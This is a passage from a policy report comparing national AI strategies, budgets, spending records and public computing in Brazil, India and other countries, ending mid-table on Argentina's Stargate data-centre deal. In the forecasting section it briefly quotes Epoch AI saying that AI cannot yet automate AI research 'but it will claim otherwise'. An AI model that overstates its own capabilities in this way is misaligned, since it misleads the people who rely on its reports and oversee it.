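NITI Aayog has come closer to using scenarios. Its October 2025 study of AI and jobs compares two paths for India's technology services industry, one with heavy job losses by 2031 and one with up to four million new jobs. The comparison gives ministers a reason to act, but both paths concern employment, and neither is a plan for AI systems that people struggle to supervise.

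### Do the plans consider very capable AI?

Very capable AI here means systems that match or exceed leading experts on most tasks, or that act for long periods with little human supervision.

Penna's summary of Brazil's current plan lists intended results that include ethical and sustainable AI as a "ferramenta para o bem-estar" (a tool for well-being), large-scale training of professionals, and language models built with Brazilian data, but it does not list very capable AI.

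NITI Aayog's 2018 paper has a short list of definitions that describes superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence and notes that it might never arrive. The paper's recommendations concern ordinary uses of AI. The later IndiaAI Mission has a safety component, and India's governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among several risks.

Indonesia's 2020–2045 strategy covers health services, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility, according to Kubernein Initiative. These are all areas where AI would be used, and the list has no separate item for highly autonomous systems. The legal text of Indonesia's newer roadmap was not yet public in October 2025. South Africa has withdrawn its draft and Argentina never carried out its 2019 plan, so neither has a plan in force.

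It is fairly clear that none of these governments organised its plan around the possibility of advanced AI, though the Brazilian or Indonesian documents may contain a sentence on it that the summaries left out.

Advice from abroad may have made it easier for national plans to leave out superintelligence. The World Bank's handbook lists misconceptions for governments to correct in public, including the idea that AI will quickly surpass human intelligence and become impossible to control. It calls superintelligence "a theoretical concern" and says current technologies are still far from that level. An official could reasonably conclude that a five-year plan didn't need to mention it. The handbook dates from December 2025, and the forecasts below show how contestable its advice had become less than a year later.

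### Plan lengths and the pace of change

AI also gets cheaper during the life of a plan. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, a model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Brazil published the final text of its plan during that period.

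A 13-fold annual fall sustained for four years would compound to roughly 28,600-fold. But Roodman and Bye find that the decline for any one score slows, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed steadily over those two years and then held, the four-year total would be nearer 7,800-fold. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Even the lowest of these rates would compound to more than 100-fold over four years.

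A public supercomputer loses value more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score falls. That cost is falling about six times faster than the price of computing power, so much of the fall presumably comes from better models and software, which the public machine can run too. A plan's judgements about what is affordable are more likely to become outdated. A ministry that rejected an AI tutor for every pupil because of cost in 2024 should probably have recalculated by 2026. Extrapolating the fall in cost over Indonesia's 25 years gives a number with no practical meaning, which is a good reason not to make detailed technical plans for 2045.

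Forecasts of AI capability are less certain than price trends but matter more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027, but not before the start of that year, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that view, the change could come before Brazil's plan ends and while South Africa is still consulting on its new draft.

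The main evidence Lifland and colleagues used was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They take this as a reason to shorten their forecasts, but it is also a reason for others to be careful with the model.

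AGI forecasts have sometimes changed quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin recalls that many people pushed their forecasts further into the future in the second half of 2025. In August 2026, however, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that its timelines had barely moved.

Epoch AI was more cautious in October 2026, when it asked whether AI could automate AI research and answered, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise." That answer is about the present, so it doesn't contradict a forecast for 2027. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also says that physical work in science will probably advance less than digital work. This matters in countries that depend heavily on farming, mining and construction, since AI could transform software long before it transforms those industries. India's technology services industry is less protected because its work is largely digital.

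A planner doesn't need to decide who is right. Even a one-in-ten chance of expert-level AI during a five-year plan would justify a scenario and a few pages on what the government would do about jobs, security and access.

### Fixed plans or rolling revision?

Fixed multi-year plans work best for things that take a long time to build. According to Penna, Brazil's 11 applied AI research centres have ten-year funding commitments. Good researchers might hesitate to join a centre that had to win its budget again every year. A fixed target also lets outsiders see when a government has missed it, while officials who can rewrite their targets each year may never have to report a failure.

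Under rolling revision, a government keeps a plan covering several years but updates it at set intervals. This suits decisions that depend on what AI can do or what it costs. Expectations about AI can change greatly after a budget is set, as they did in the European Union. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. They later expected it within a year.

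Bjurman Bergman and Appaya suggest reviewing a strategy at least once a year and revising it every three to five years. Finland, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany, which scored highest in Azin and Zandhessami's study, typically review their strategies every 12 to 24 months. But the study measured how well the parts of a strategy fit together on paper, so it can't show that frequent reviews lead to better results.

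If a strategy takes eight to ten months to write, rewriting it in full every year would occupy a country's few specialists almost continuously.

Governments would do better to keep their commitments to people, data and buildings fixed, and to review their choices about chips, models and autonomous systems every year. Brazil is already partly set up to do this. The group that monitors its plan can propose adjustments as well as report on progress, according to *Plano Brasileiro de IA*, a set of slides on the plan. The group would have a stronger basis for proposing them if the government decided in advance which events trigger a review, such as a supplier halting chip shipments or credible evidence that AI is doing most of a frontier lab's research. Otherwise the annual report could record steady progress towards targets that no longer make sense.

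## How much of the planned money has been spent?

By February 2026, almost two years after India's Cabinet approved the five-year IndiaAI Mission, the agency running it had received about 4% of the planned money. As of December 2025, Brazil had not published how much it had spent on its plan, so nobody outside the government can work out the same figure there.

Announcements tend to mix up four amounts. A planned total is what a government expects a programme to cost over its whole life, and is not binding. A budget appropriation is legal permission to spend up to a limit, usually for one year. A signed contract commits the government to pay a particular supplier, researcher or borrower. Money paid is the amount that has left the treasury.

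### Where Brazil's R$23 billion comes from

Valadares puts the PBIA at R$23.03 billion for 2024–2028. More than half, R$12.72 billion, is credit from the federal innovation agency Finep, the national development bank BNDES and other lenders. Companies have to repay it, so the public pays only for any interest-rate subsidy and any losses on bad loans. The national science fund provides R$5.57 billion in grants, and the ordinary federal budget provides R$2.90 billion. The rest comes from private firms (R$1.06 billion), state-owned companies (R$0.43 billion) and other sources (R$0.36 billion).

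Luis Fernandes, then acting science minister, told senators in October 2025 that the plan included only confirmed sources of money, according to the hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). That seems to conflict with Valadares's slides, which mark all R$2.90 billion from the federal budget as a projection that must be confirmed each year. The science fund is more secure. Fernandes said it supplies about two-thirds of the plan's money, counting both loans and grants, and that the plan would not exist if Congress had not banned the government from freezing the fund's money.

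A Brazilian government table from April 2025 lists the planned cost of all 54 main actions and the science-fund grants set aside for each. Adding up these amounts by area gives the following totals.

| Area | Planned (R$ million) | Grants (R$ million) | Actions with grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and development | 5,808 | 3,980 | 13 of 13 |
| Training and public awareness | 1,148 | 450 | 4 of 8 |
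| Public services | 1,758 | 115 | 2 of 19 |
| Business innovation | 13,760 | 1,143 | 6 of 9 |
| Support for regulation | 102 | 89 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 22,576 | 5,777 | 28 of 54 |

Another R$435 million for short-term projects brings the total to about R$23.0 billion. (Some of the ministry's slides give R$23.23 billion, because they put public services at R$1.96 billion. The individual actions support the lower figure.)

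One planned supercomputer accounts for R$1.8 billion, nearly a third of all the grants. In public services, the grants for 17 of the 19 actions were still under review, including those for a R$1 billion government cloud. An action without a grant may still have other funding. For example, the federal budget is meant to pay for new undergraduate AI courses, and the "private sector" is meant to pay for a R$250 million training programme in companies. But Valadares links that programme to a law that gives technology firms tax benefits in return for research spending, so taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

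### The R$9.1 billion for industry

The largest action in the plan, Action 48, is meant to fund AI projects that serve the government's industrial policy. It accounts for R$9.1 billion, about 40% of the total, and has no science-fund grants.

The money for this action is credit. Fernandes told senators that Finep had supported 596 projects with R$4.5 billion by July 2025, and that BNDES had supported 12 larger ones with R$1.2 billion. The total of R$5.7 billion is 63% of the action's planned money, which would make it by far the furthest along of the plan's large items.

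There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Valadares's slides from August 2025 give the same R$5.7 billion as the amount that Finep and the science fund had disbursed across 787 projects, without BNDES. The two accounts can't both be right. Marconi Viana of BNDES also gave the hearing a different total for the bank, R$1.47 billion in 14 operations since January 2023, a year and a half before the plan's launch. Viana included any project that involved AI in either the production process or the final product. By that definition, a loan for a mostly conventional factory upgrade could count as AI investment.

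Brazilian companies have borrowed a lot of money for projects with some AI in them, but it is unknown how much of that they would have borrowed without the plan.

The same problem affects some of the research grants. The ministry reports R$125 million for more than 800 AI projects, but these were AI proposals that won money in two general research competitions, where they made up 8% of all the proposals.

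### What Brazil has paid

The clearest payment record in Valadares's slides covers a small programme in which Finep gives grants to firms that develop AI for public bodies. By August 2025, Finep had approved R$74.7 million for 25 projects and paid R$40.5 million, or 54%. It had paid 86% of the first round of grants, 61% of the second and 11% of the third. One would expect this pattern from a working programme that pays in instalments.

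For the whole plan, the ministry reported only that 31% of actions had been delivered or started and that another 48% would begin in the second half of 2025. That measure counts a R$500,000 set of guidelines the same as Action 48, and an action that has barely begun the same as a finished one.

An action can count as started for a long time, as with the supercomputer. Fernandes said in October 2025 that the purchase was under way. In August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that the president had changed the plan to two machines. Eight days later the government announced an AI package, worth R$2.5 billion according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) and R$2.2 billion according to Executive Digest's *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 ME para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*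 (2026). Much of this money appears to be in the plan already, so adding it to the R$23 billion would probably count it twice. In September, *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital* (Strickland and Borges, 2026) still described the purchase as an announced action that would go through a competitive tender. More than two years after the plan's launch, its largest grant-funded item apparently had no signed contract.

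### The Senate's evaluation

The Brazilian Senate's science committee spent 2025 evaluating the country's AI policy, and Senado Federal's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2025) sets out the results. The rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, was science minister when the ministry issued the previous AI strategy in 2021. The evaluation covers that strategy and its successor. It rates eight of nine criteria as partially met, including budget planning, and the ninth, risk management and internal control, as insufficiently met.

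The evaluation's main finding on spending is that no published table shows, year by year, which budget lines belong to the policy, how much Congress authorised and how much the government spent. No public dashboard connects spending to results either. Spending "seems to advance" in separate components, such as infrastructure and research, but the evaluation gives no total. Senators therefore could not establish how much of the R$23 billion had been spent, even after a year of hearings with the ministries in charge.

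The evaluation's criticism that the plan lacks quantified targets is overstated, because the ministry's slides contain many, such as 5,000 new places on AI degree courses within three years. An education ministry official told the October hearing that 8,104 places had been created in 2024 alone, some of them at private universities. The plan came out at the end of July 2024, so it is unlikely to have produced all of them. Brazil needs a way to tell which results its money paid for. Caetano Penna of CGEE, the centre that supports the science ministry, told the same hearing that CGEE had indicators for the actions and expected a public tracking panel by the end of 2025. In December, the evaluation still recommended that the government create one.

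### India's shrinking allocations

India's accounts are easier to follow because the IndiaAI Mission has its own budget line. The planned total is ₹10,372 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about ₹104 billion. Each February the finance minister presents a budget estimate for the year starting in April. A year later the government publishes a revised estimate, and a year after that it reports the actual spending.

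Outlook Business's *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* gives the first year's estimates, and Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives that year's actual spending and the later allocations.

| Financial year | Budget estimate (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Actual (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not in the February 2026 budget |
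| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Due in February 2027 | – |

In the first year, the government spent 3.5% of the original allocation. The ₹800 crore for 2025–26 is a revised estimate, although ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) described it as actual use. The website veda.ng, citing a written answer to the upper house of parliament, reports that IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore by 9 February 2026. Even if all of it arrived in 2025–26, that is only about half of the revised estimate, with seven weeks of the financial year left. IndiaAI may also not have passed all of this money on to companies and researchers.

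If the government spends the full ₹800 crore and then the full ₹1,000 crore, it will have spent about ₹1,819 crore by March 2027, three years into the mission. That is 18% of the planned total. Spending the rest would require almost ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the 2026–27 allocation. The government looks much more likely to extend the mission or to underspend without announcing it.

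### Indonesia, South Africa and Argentina

In a white paper of August 2025, Indonesia's digital ministry suggested a sovereign AI fund for 2027–2029 but didn't say how large it would be. The fund would be managed mainly by Danantara, the state investment fund. Because Danantara is supposed to earn a return, it may prefer data centres to safety testing or datasets in small languages.

South Africa has no approved AI policy to attach a budget to. Public support for AI comes through the ordinary science budget, which helps pay for the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, a network of university research groups. Foreign aid fills some gaps in South Africa and Indonesia. For example, Germany's FAIR Forward programme has supported open datasets and AI training in both countries. Private companies are paying for most of the large new data centres, but they decide what to build.

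Argentina's government supports AI mostly by funding science in general, through universities and the national research council. A 2021 law set yearly targets that would have raised national science spending to 1% of economic output by 2032. Spending instead fell from about 0.3% in 2023 to about 0.2% in 2024, and the budget law for 2026 repealed the targets. RIGI, the incentive regime for large investments, offers tax relief instead of grants, and the government gives up that revenue only once a project qualifies.

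### Comparing Brazil and India

The planned totals look large because they cover five years and, in Brazil's case, include loans. The table shows the yearly amounts relative to GDP, taken as roughly R$12 trillion for Brazil and ₹330 trillion for India.

| Measure | Yearly amount | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, whole plan | R$23.03 billion ÷ 5 = R$4.61 billion | 0.038% |
| Brazil, science-fund grants and federal budget only | R$8.47 billion ÷ 5 = R$1.69 billion | 0.014% |
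| India, planned total | ₹103.7 billion ÷ 5 = ₹20.7 billion | 0.006% |
| India, money received by February 2026 | ₹4.0 billion ÷ 2 = ₹2.0 billion | 0.0006% |

Relative to the size of each country's economy, Brazil's plan is six times as large as India's with loans and smaller sources included, and a little more than twice as large without them. India's planned total is about ₹71 for each of its 1.45 billion people over five years, but the agency had received less than ₹3 per person.

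### Slow procurement or low commitment?

Governments can reply that low spending early in a programme reflects slow procurement. Officials have to write tenders, hear appeals and check deliveries before they pay anyone, and India's 2024 general election also delayed its full budget until July. Finep's grants support this reply, since the share paid rises steadily with the age of the round. India's approvals support it too. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the mission had approved subsidised computing for 237 projects and selected 20 proposals for home-built models. Many of those payments would fall due only as the teams do the work.

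Slow spending is also common across India's government. Business Standard's *Skill development, corporate affairs ministries top H1 FY27 underspenders* (2026) reports that only 19 of 47 major ministries had used more than 45% of their yearly allocation by the halfway point of 2026–27. But using 3.5% in a year is much slower than using less than 45% in six months. Parliament doesn't always accept procedural explanations, either. Business Standard's *Parl panel flags underspending in Atal Innovation Mission by NITI Aayog* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee was unconvinced when officials blamed the programme's underspending on the need for new checks on recipients.

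The next year's budget is a better test of commitment, because a government that is only slow to spend should keep the money available for later bills. India instead halved its allocation for 2026–27. Telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reports that officials called this part of a deliberate strategy. The finance ministry may simply have declined to set aside money that the mission has shown it can't spend, in which case slow procurement would have caused the smaller commitment.

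Delayed spending harms some parts of a plan less than others. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, points out that computing subsidies take more than 40% of the mission's planned total, although computing gets cheaper every year without India's help. A ministry that buys its computing two years late will probably get more for its money, though its researchers will have waited two years for it. Delaying spending on datasets in Indian languages brings no such saving.

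## How do governments provide computing power at home?

India and Brazil both have large budgets for computing power. India pays part of the hourly price of renting chips that private companies own and run, while Brazil wants to own a large computer. Indian researchers have been renting subsidised chips since 2025, but Brazil still had no supplier in November 2026.

### India's rented chips

The agency that runs the IndiaAI Mission gets access to chips through tenders. Cloud companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the rate, and other bidders can join by matching it. Fourteen providers have joined. Each one buys and houses its own chips and bears the loss if nobody rents them.

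India's first target was 10,000 GPUs. By February 2026 the pool had more than 38,000, plus 1,050 TPUs (Google's AI chips), according to *Democratising AI in India* (PIB, 2026), a briefing from the government's press office. The government promised 20,000 more GPUs that month, but at the end of June *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) still put the total at just over 38,000.

Users apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal. Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government agencies are eligible. Applicants say how many hours they need and how much subsidy they want, and larger requests go through an extra review.

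The advertised price is ₹65 per GPU-hour (one hour's use of one GPU), or about 70 US cents. PIB calls this nearly a third of the global average. The ₹65 figure is probably an average across old and new chips, since *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025) gives the price only as "under Rs. 100/hour". The comparison with world prices is hard to check without a price for each type of chip.

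Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant whom Singh interviewed, says vouchers typically cover 40–60% of the cost. If ₹65 is the price after a 40% subsidy, the provider receives about ₹108, of which the government pays ₹43. Start-ups that build national models have different terms. Jain reports that eight of them would get support worth up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of that support as a grant and 60% in return for shares in the company.

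The state will also own some chips. A secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications" was under construction in December 2025, and public institutions already run older machines such as AIRAWAT, an AI supercomputer launched in 2023. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that AIRAWAT had suffered downtime. He thinks the mission has not yet fully worked out how to run computers reliably enough for researchers to plan around them.

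### What can a month on 1,000 GPUs train?

Suppose a university team rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. At a subsidized price of ₹65 an hour, the team would pay ₹46.8 million, about half a million dollars. If the subsidy covers 40% of the full price, the government would pay another ₹31.2 million.

A common rule of thumb gives the size of model this could train:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

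For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. (Brazil's supercomputer tender, FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), uses the same formula to check how efficiently bidders' machines train a model.)

An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. A well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that, so in 720,000 hours the team would get about 10^24 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation, that is enough to train a model with about 93 billion parameters on 1.9 trillion tokens of text. Developers now tend to train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. With 15 trillion tokens, the same amount of computation could train a model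 with 11 or 12 billion parameters.

Those figures cover only one successful run, not experiments or failed runs. They also assume the training text exists, which is doubtful for most Indian languages. Subbarao told Singh that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a thin training corpus.

Training a frontier model takes far more computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The university team would have to run its 1,000 GPUs for about 40 years to match that, and newer frontier models have probably used more.

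The team might also struggle to keep its chips for the full month. Kate says leases last at most seven days, which creates "real operational risk" even for fine-tuning, the much shorter job of adapting an existing model. The team can save its progress and resume later, but only if enough chips are free when the next lease starts.

### How much of India's pool is in use?

The number of chips in the pool shows what providers have agreed to offer, but it is a poor guide to how much the chips are used. One early recipient was Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the government chose in April 2025 to build a national language model. It was due to receive 4,096 H100s for six months, which is up to 18 million GPU-hours, or 25 times the university team's allocation.

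Kate estimates that training accounts for around 80% of the GPU-hours consumed, although more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference, which means running a finished model for users. These figures are compatible because a few training jobs can use more GPU time than hundreds of chatbots. But both are one consultant's estimates, and the mission would be better placed to publish actual figures.

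The mission's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much of the pool was used. Keeping 38,000 GPUs busy for a year would take 333 million GPU-hours and, at ₹43 an hour, ₹14.4 billion in subsidies. By February 2026 the mission had received only about ₹4.0 billion for all its work since 2024, enough for about three and a half months of full use even if all of it had gone on computing. Providers may have been waiting for large payments, but it seems more likely that users had left much of the pool idle.

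The main advantage of this model is that India's government pays only for the hours people use, so idle chips cost it little. One disadvantage is that companies choose which chips to offer, and Subbarao says many of those in the pool suit inference better than large-scale training. The pool is also spread over many data centres. A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over very fast connections, so 38,000 GPUs at 14 companies can't do the work of one 38,000-GPU machine.

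### Brazil's two machines

Brazil's AI package of August 2026 is worth R$2.2 billion, according to *Brazil* (2026), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa. Almost all of the money is for a supercomputer in Rio Grande do Norte, at R$959 million, and a computing centre in Rio de Janeiro, at R$1.276 billion over five years.

The Rio project is a partnership between Brazil's national research and education network and two Chinese companies, Huawei and iFlytek. It is due to start operating in July 2027 and will train a national language model, according to *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026). CDO Magazine reported that there is an open tender for the other machine and that unnamed officials expected the American company Nvidia to win it. Buying from both China and the United States makes it harder for either to cut Brazil off completely. But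 Brazil's engineers will have to maintain two sets of software, because programs written for Nvidia's chips need extra work to run on Huawei's.

The tender is for a machine in Macaíba, near Natal, that the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC) would run. FACC, a foundation that supports the laboratory, is handling the purchase. The supplier would get a third of the price on signing, a third when the laboratory gives final acceptance and a third a year later. It would also have to guarantee the equipment for at least five years. FACC would disqualify any bidder whose system didn't let users export their trained models in an open format and run them on another company's hardware. This requirement is useful for a country worried about dependence.

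The scoring rules are less reassuring because, in the August version, FACC set no minimum benchmark results and marked each bid against the best one it received. A sole bidder would therefore earn full marks for speed with any valid result.

FACC later cut the weight of price from 30% to 10% of the score and gave 20% to production in Brazil, leaving technical quality at 70%, according to Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*. Under the price formula, a bid 25% above the cheapest would now lose two points out of 100 instead of six. Queiroz points out that a supplier could earn the points for local production even if the main chips were still foreign designs.

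On 29 October FACC cancelled the bid opening planned for 4 November so that it could revise the specifications again, and it set no new date. Once it republishes the tender, companies will have another 35 working days to bid, so it will probably choose a supplier in 2027. The supplier could then take up to 520 days to deliver. The government had planned to start using the machine in late 2027, but 2028 or 2029 now looks more realistic, which could be after Brazil's AI plan ends in 2028.

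The contract does require the supplier to provide access to at least 5% of the promised capacity while it builds the machine. FACC extended the deadline for this interim access from 90 to 180 days after signing and allowed the supplier to provide it remotely. Queiroz found no clear requirement that the interim computers be in Brazil, so the first users may be working on servers abroad, even though the machine is meant to reduce foreign dependence.

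### Would it be one of the world's most powerful?

Brazil's AI plan originally aimed for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. By August 2026 the science minister, Luciana Santos, was promising one in the top ten, with a capacity of 7,200 petaflops. A petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second.

The figure of 7,200 petaflops is not directly comparable with those in TOP500, the main world ranking of supercomputers. In the June edition, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine leads with 2,198 petaflops, followed by El Capitan in the United States with 1,809. TOP500 (2026) measures double-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 bits. Scientists need that precision to simulate weather or nuclear reactions. AI models can work with much less precise numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, which chips can process many times faster.

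Brazil's figure must refer to this rougher arithmetic, because the site can supply only 3 megawatts to the machine. Each leading AI chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs around 2 kilowatts, so the site can power about 1,500 chips. They could plausibly reach 7,200 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, but perhaps only 60 petaflops in double precision, less than 3% of LineShine's score. The government's comparison with Santos Dumont, Brazil's current leader at 27 petaflops, probably also mixes the two kinds of arithmetic.

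A top-ten place among AI machines isn't realistic either, unless the list leaves out private companies. The largest commercial AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt, more than 300 times the power limit at Macaíba. Public machines can also be large. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

The table compares the Brazilian machine with the Indian examples. It assumes 16-bit training at 40% of peak speed and treats every GPU in India's pool as an H100, which overstates the pool's computing power.

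| Hardware | Training operations in 30 days | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPUs from India's pool | 1.0 × 10^24 | 40 years |
| Brazil's planned machine | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 years |
| India's whole pool, if it could work as one machine | 3.9 × 10^25 | 13 months |

The Brazilian machine could still be very useful, because in a month it could train a model with about 40 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which no public computer in Brazil can do today. Aiming for a high world ranking doesn't make the machine more useful, and it gives officials a reason to quote whichever measure is most flattering.

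### Brazil's cloud and its own chips

Santos also said that 60% of Brazil's data processing takes place abroad and that the country would now be able to do it at home. A supercomputer for training models would move little of this processing to Brazil, because most of it consists of ordinary tasks such as storing files and running websites. The government's proposed "Brazilian Cloud" would address these tasks more directly by providing a domestic alternative to the large foreign providers of storage and processing.

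Brazil's cloud project was at a very early stage in August 2026. The management ministry, the state data-processing company Serpro, an industrial development agency and the development bank BNDES had signed an agreement to design it. They then asked companies for ideas in the *Caderno de Apoio da Escuta de Mercado sobre Solução de Nuvem Brasileira* (2026). That document still referred to the "eventual" creation of a partnership, so the cloud had no builder or opening date.

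The science ministry expects chip development to take longer still, at 10–15 years, according to Vilela. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will work with partners in Barcelona on processors that use RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a chip carries out. Companies can design RISC-V chips without paying for a licence, though they still need a factory to make them. The work could train chip designers, but it won't supply the machines in the current plan.

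### Public computing in South Africa, Indonesia and Argentina

Public machines in the other three countries are much smaller and mostly serve general science. South Africa's Lengau, which the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town launched in 2016, has a peak speed of about one petaflop in double precision. It consists mainly of CPUs and has only a few dozen GPUs, so it suits climate simulation better than language models.

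Argentina's Clementina XXI supercomputer, which the national weather service hosts, has a peak speed of about 15 petaflops and nearly 300 Intel GPUs. Researchers could use it to adapt a small model, although forecasters and scientists in other fields also need it. Indonesia's national research agency, BRIN, runs shared computers for scientists, but private firms such as the telecoms company Indosat have bought most of the newer AI chips in the country.

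### Who should get the time?

If India shared its 38,000 GPUs equally among the 237 projects it had approved by August 2026, each would get about 160. That is plenty for fine-tuning a model but too few for training a large one in a reasonable time, so someone has to decide which projects get more.

The simplest rule for allocating computing power is first come, first served. It is cheap to run and leaves officials little room for favouritism. But Subbarao argues that it favours institutions that already have staff to write proposals and handle the paperwork. A small college with a better idea might apply too late.

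Subbarao would prefer a tiered system. Researchers working on AI safety or multilingual software would get a basic allocation with very little paperwork. Start-ups whose products have public value would get a first allocation and could earn more by showing results. As the head of an institute's research arm, Subbarao has an interest in putting researchers first. Results would also be hard to judge, because a chatbot company can count its users within weeks, while a safety researcher may spend a year on an experiment that finds nothing.

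Hari Balaji, a technology consultant at EY India, wants to concentrate the GPUs on "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much for frontier models. This is a good argument against splitting the pool into 237 equal pieces. It is less convincing as a case for trying to reach the frontier, because even one team with the whole pool would need more than a year to match a training run from 2025. Concentration makes more sense for mid-sized models, where a few thousand chips for several months can make a difference.

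Jain's paper proposes treating computing power, datasets and models as shared public resources, much as India did with digital payments and identity. The government would start with simple pieces, such as directories and common rules for access, and might later add a system for coordinating computing time across providers. The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser published the paper to encourage discussion, not as formal policy.

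The comparison works well for datasets and models, which any number of people can copy, but less well for computing power, because an hour that one team uses is unavailable to others. Common rules could spare researchers from applying to several providers separately, but they wouldn't determine who goes first when the best chips are fully booked. Jain acknowledges that a badly designed access system could also create new bottlenecks and exclude small institutions.

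The evidence so far favours granting small allocations almost automatically and holding open competitions for a few large ones that last for months. India's extra review for big requests is a step towards this, though its seven-day leases hinder it. If much of the pool is idle, small users shouldn't have to queue, and the mission can reserve its scrutiny for requests to use the scarce clusters suited to training.

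Inference needs separate treatment from training because a start-up that serves customers on subsidised chips needs them every day, whereas a training run ends. The start-up may also have promised its customers a fixed price. Kate says short contracts and uncertain prices are already a major worry for such firms. A subsidy with a published end date would at least let them plan for paying the full price.

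Brazil will face the same choices with a single machine. Its government has promised computing time to companies, universities, scientific institutions and public bodies, and the tender leaves it to the project's rules to determine how that time is divided. A training run that used every chip for a month would shut out all other users until it finished.

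## What do countries gain by hosting foreign data centres?

Brazil's officials will have to ration time on one public machine, while commercial data centres there may hold many times more chips and have no obligation to serve local users. Private plans are also much larger than public ones in India, where investment pledges announced around the February 2026 AI summit came to about $250 billion, more than 200 times the planned budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

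### How a hosting deal works

A developer, usually a property, energy or cloud company, looks for land near high-voltage lines and fibre-optic cables. It arranges an electricity supply, asks the government for tax terms and looks for a customer, known as an offtaker, that will commit to buying the computing capacity for years. Lenders care a great deal about that commitment because a half-used data centre with ageing chips is poor security for a loan. Once the customer signs, the developer can borrow, order equipment and build.

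Many projects have only some of these parts. Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Argentina's cold, windy Patagonia region but had no customer by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). Pampa Energía, one of Argentina's biggest power companies, had gas-fired electricity to offer a data centre but was still looking for a developer.

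### What happened to Stargate Argentina?

On 10 October 2025, two weeks before Argentina's midterm elections, President Javier Milei's office celebrated a plan for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts in Patagonia, costing up to $25 billion. The price is plausible, since Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt centre implies about $19 billion for one half that size.

The agreement behind the announcement was a letter of intent between OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine energy and infrastructure company. OpenAI's *Argentina’s AI opportunity* (2025) says the letter is "to explore" a project that Sur Energy would lead, and calls buying the centre's computing power only a "potential opportunity" for OpenAI. Sur Energy's co-founder, Emiliano Kargieman, described a firmer deal, telling an interviewer that OpenAI had committed to buying the computing power. OpenAI's wording is the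 safer guide, since OpenAI would be paying.

Kargieman hoped to start building in 2026 and open in early 2027. Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a researcher who tracks large investments for the environmental group FARN said nobody had presented the project to the government, and that the economy ministry acknowledged nothing backed up the original statement of intent. The table shows what the public knew then about each part of the deal.

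| Part of the deal | Stargate Argentina in May 2026 |
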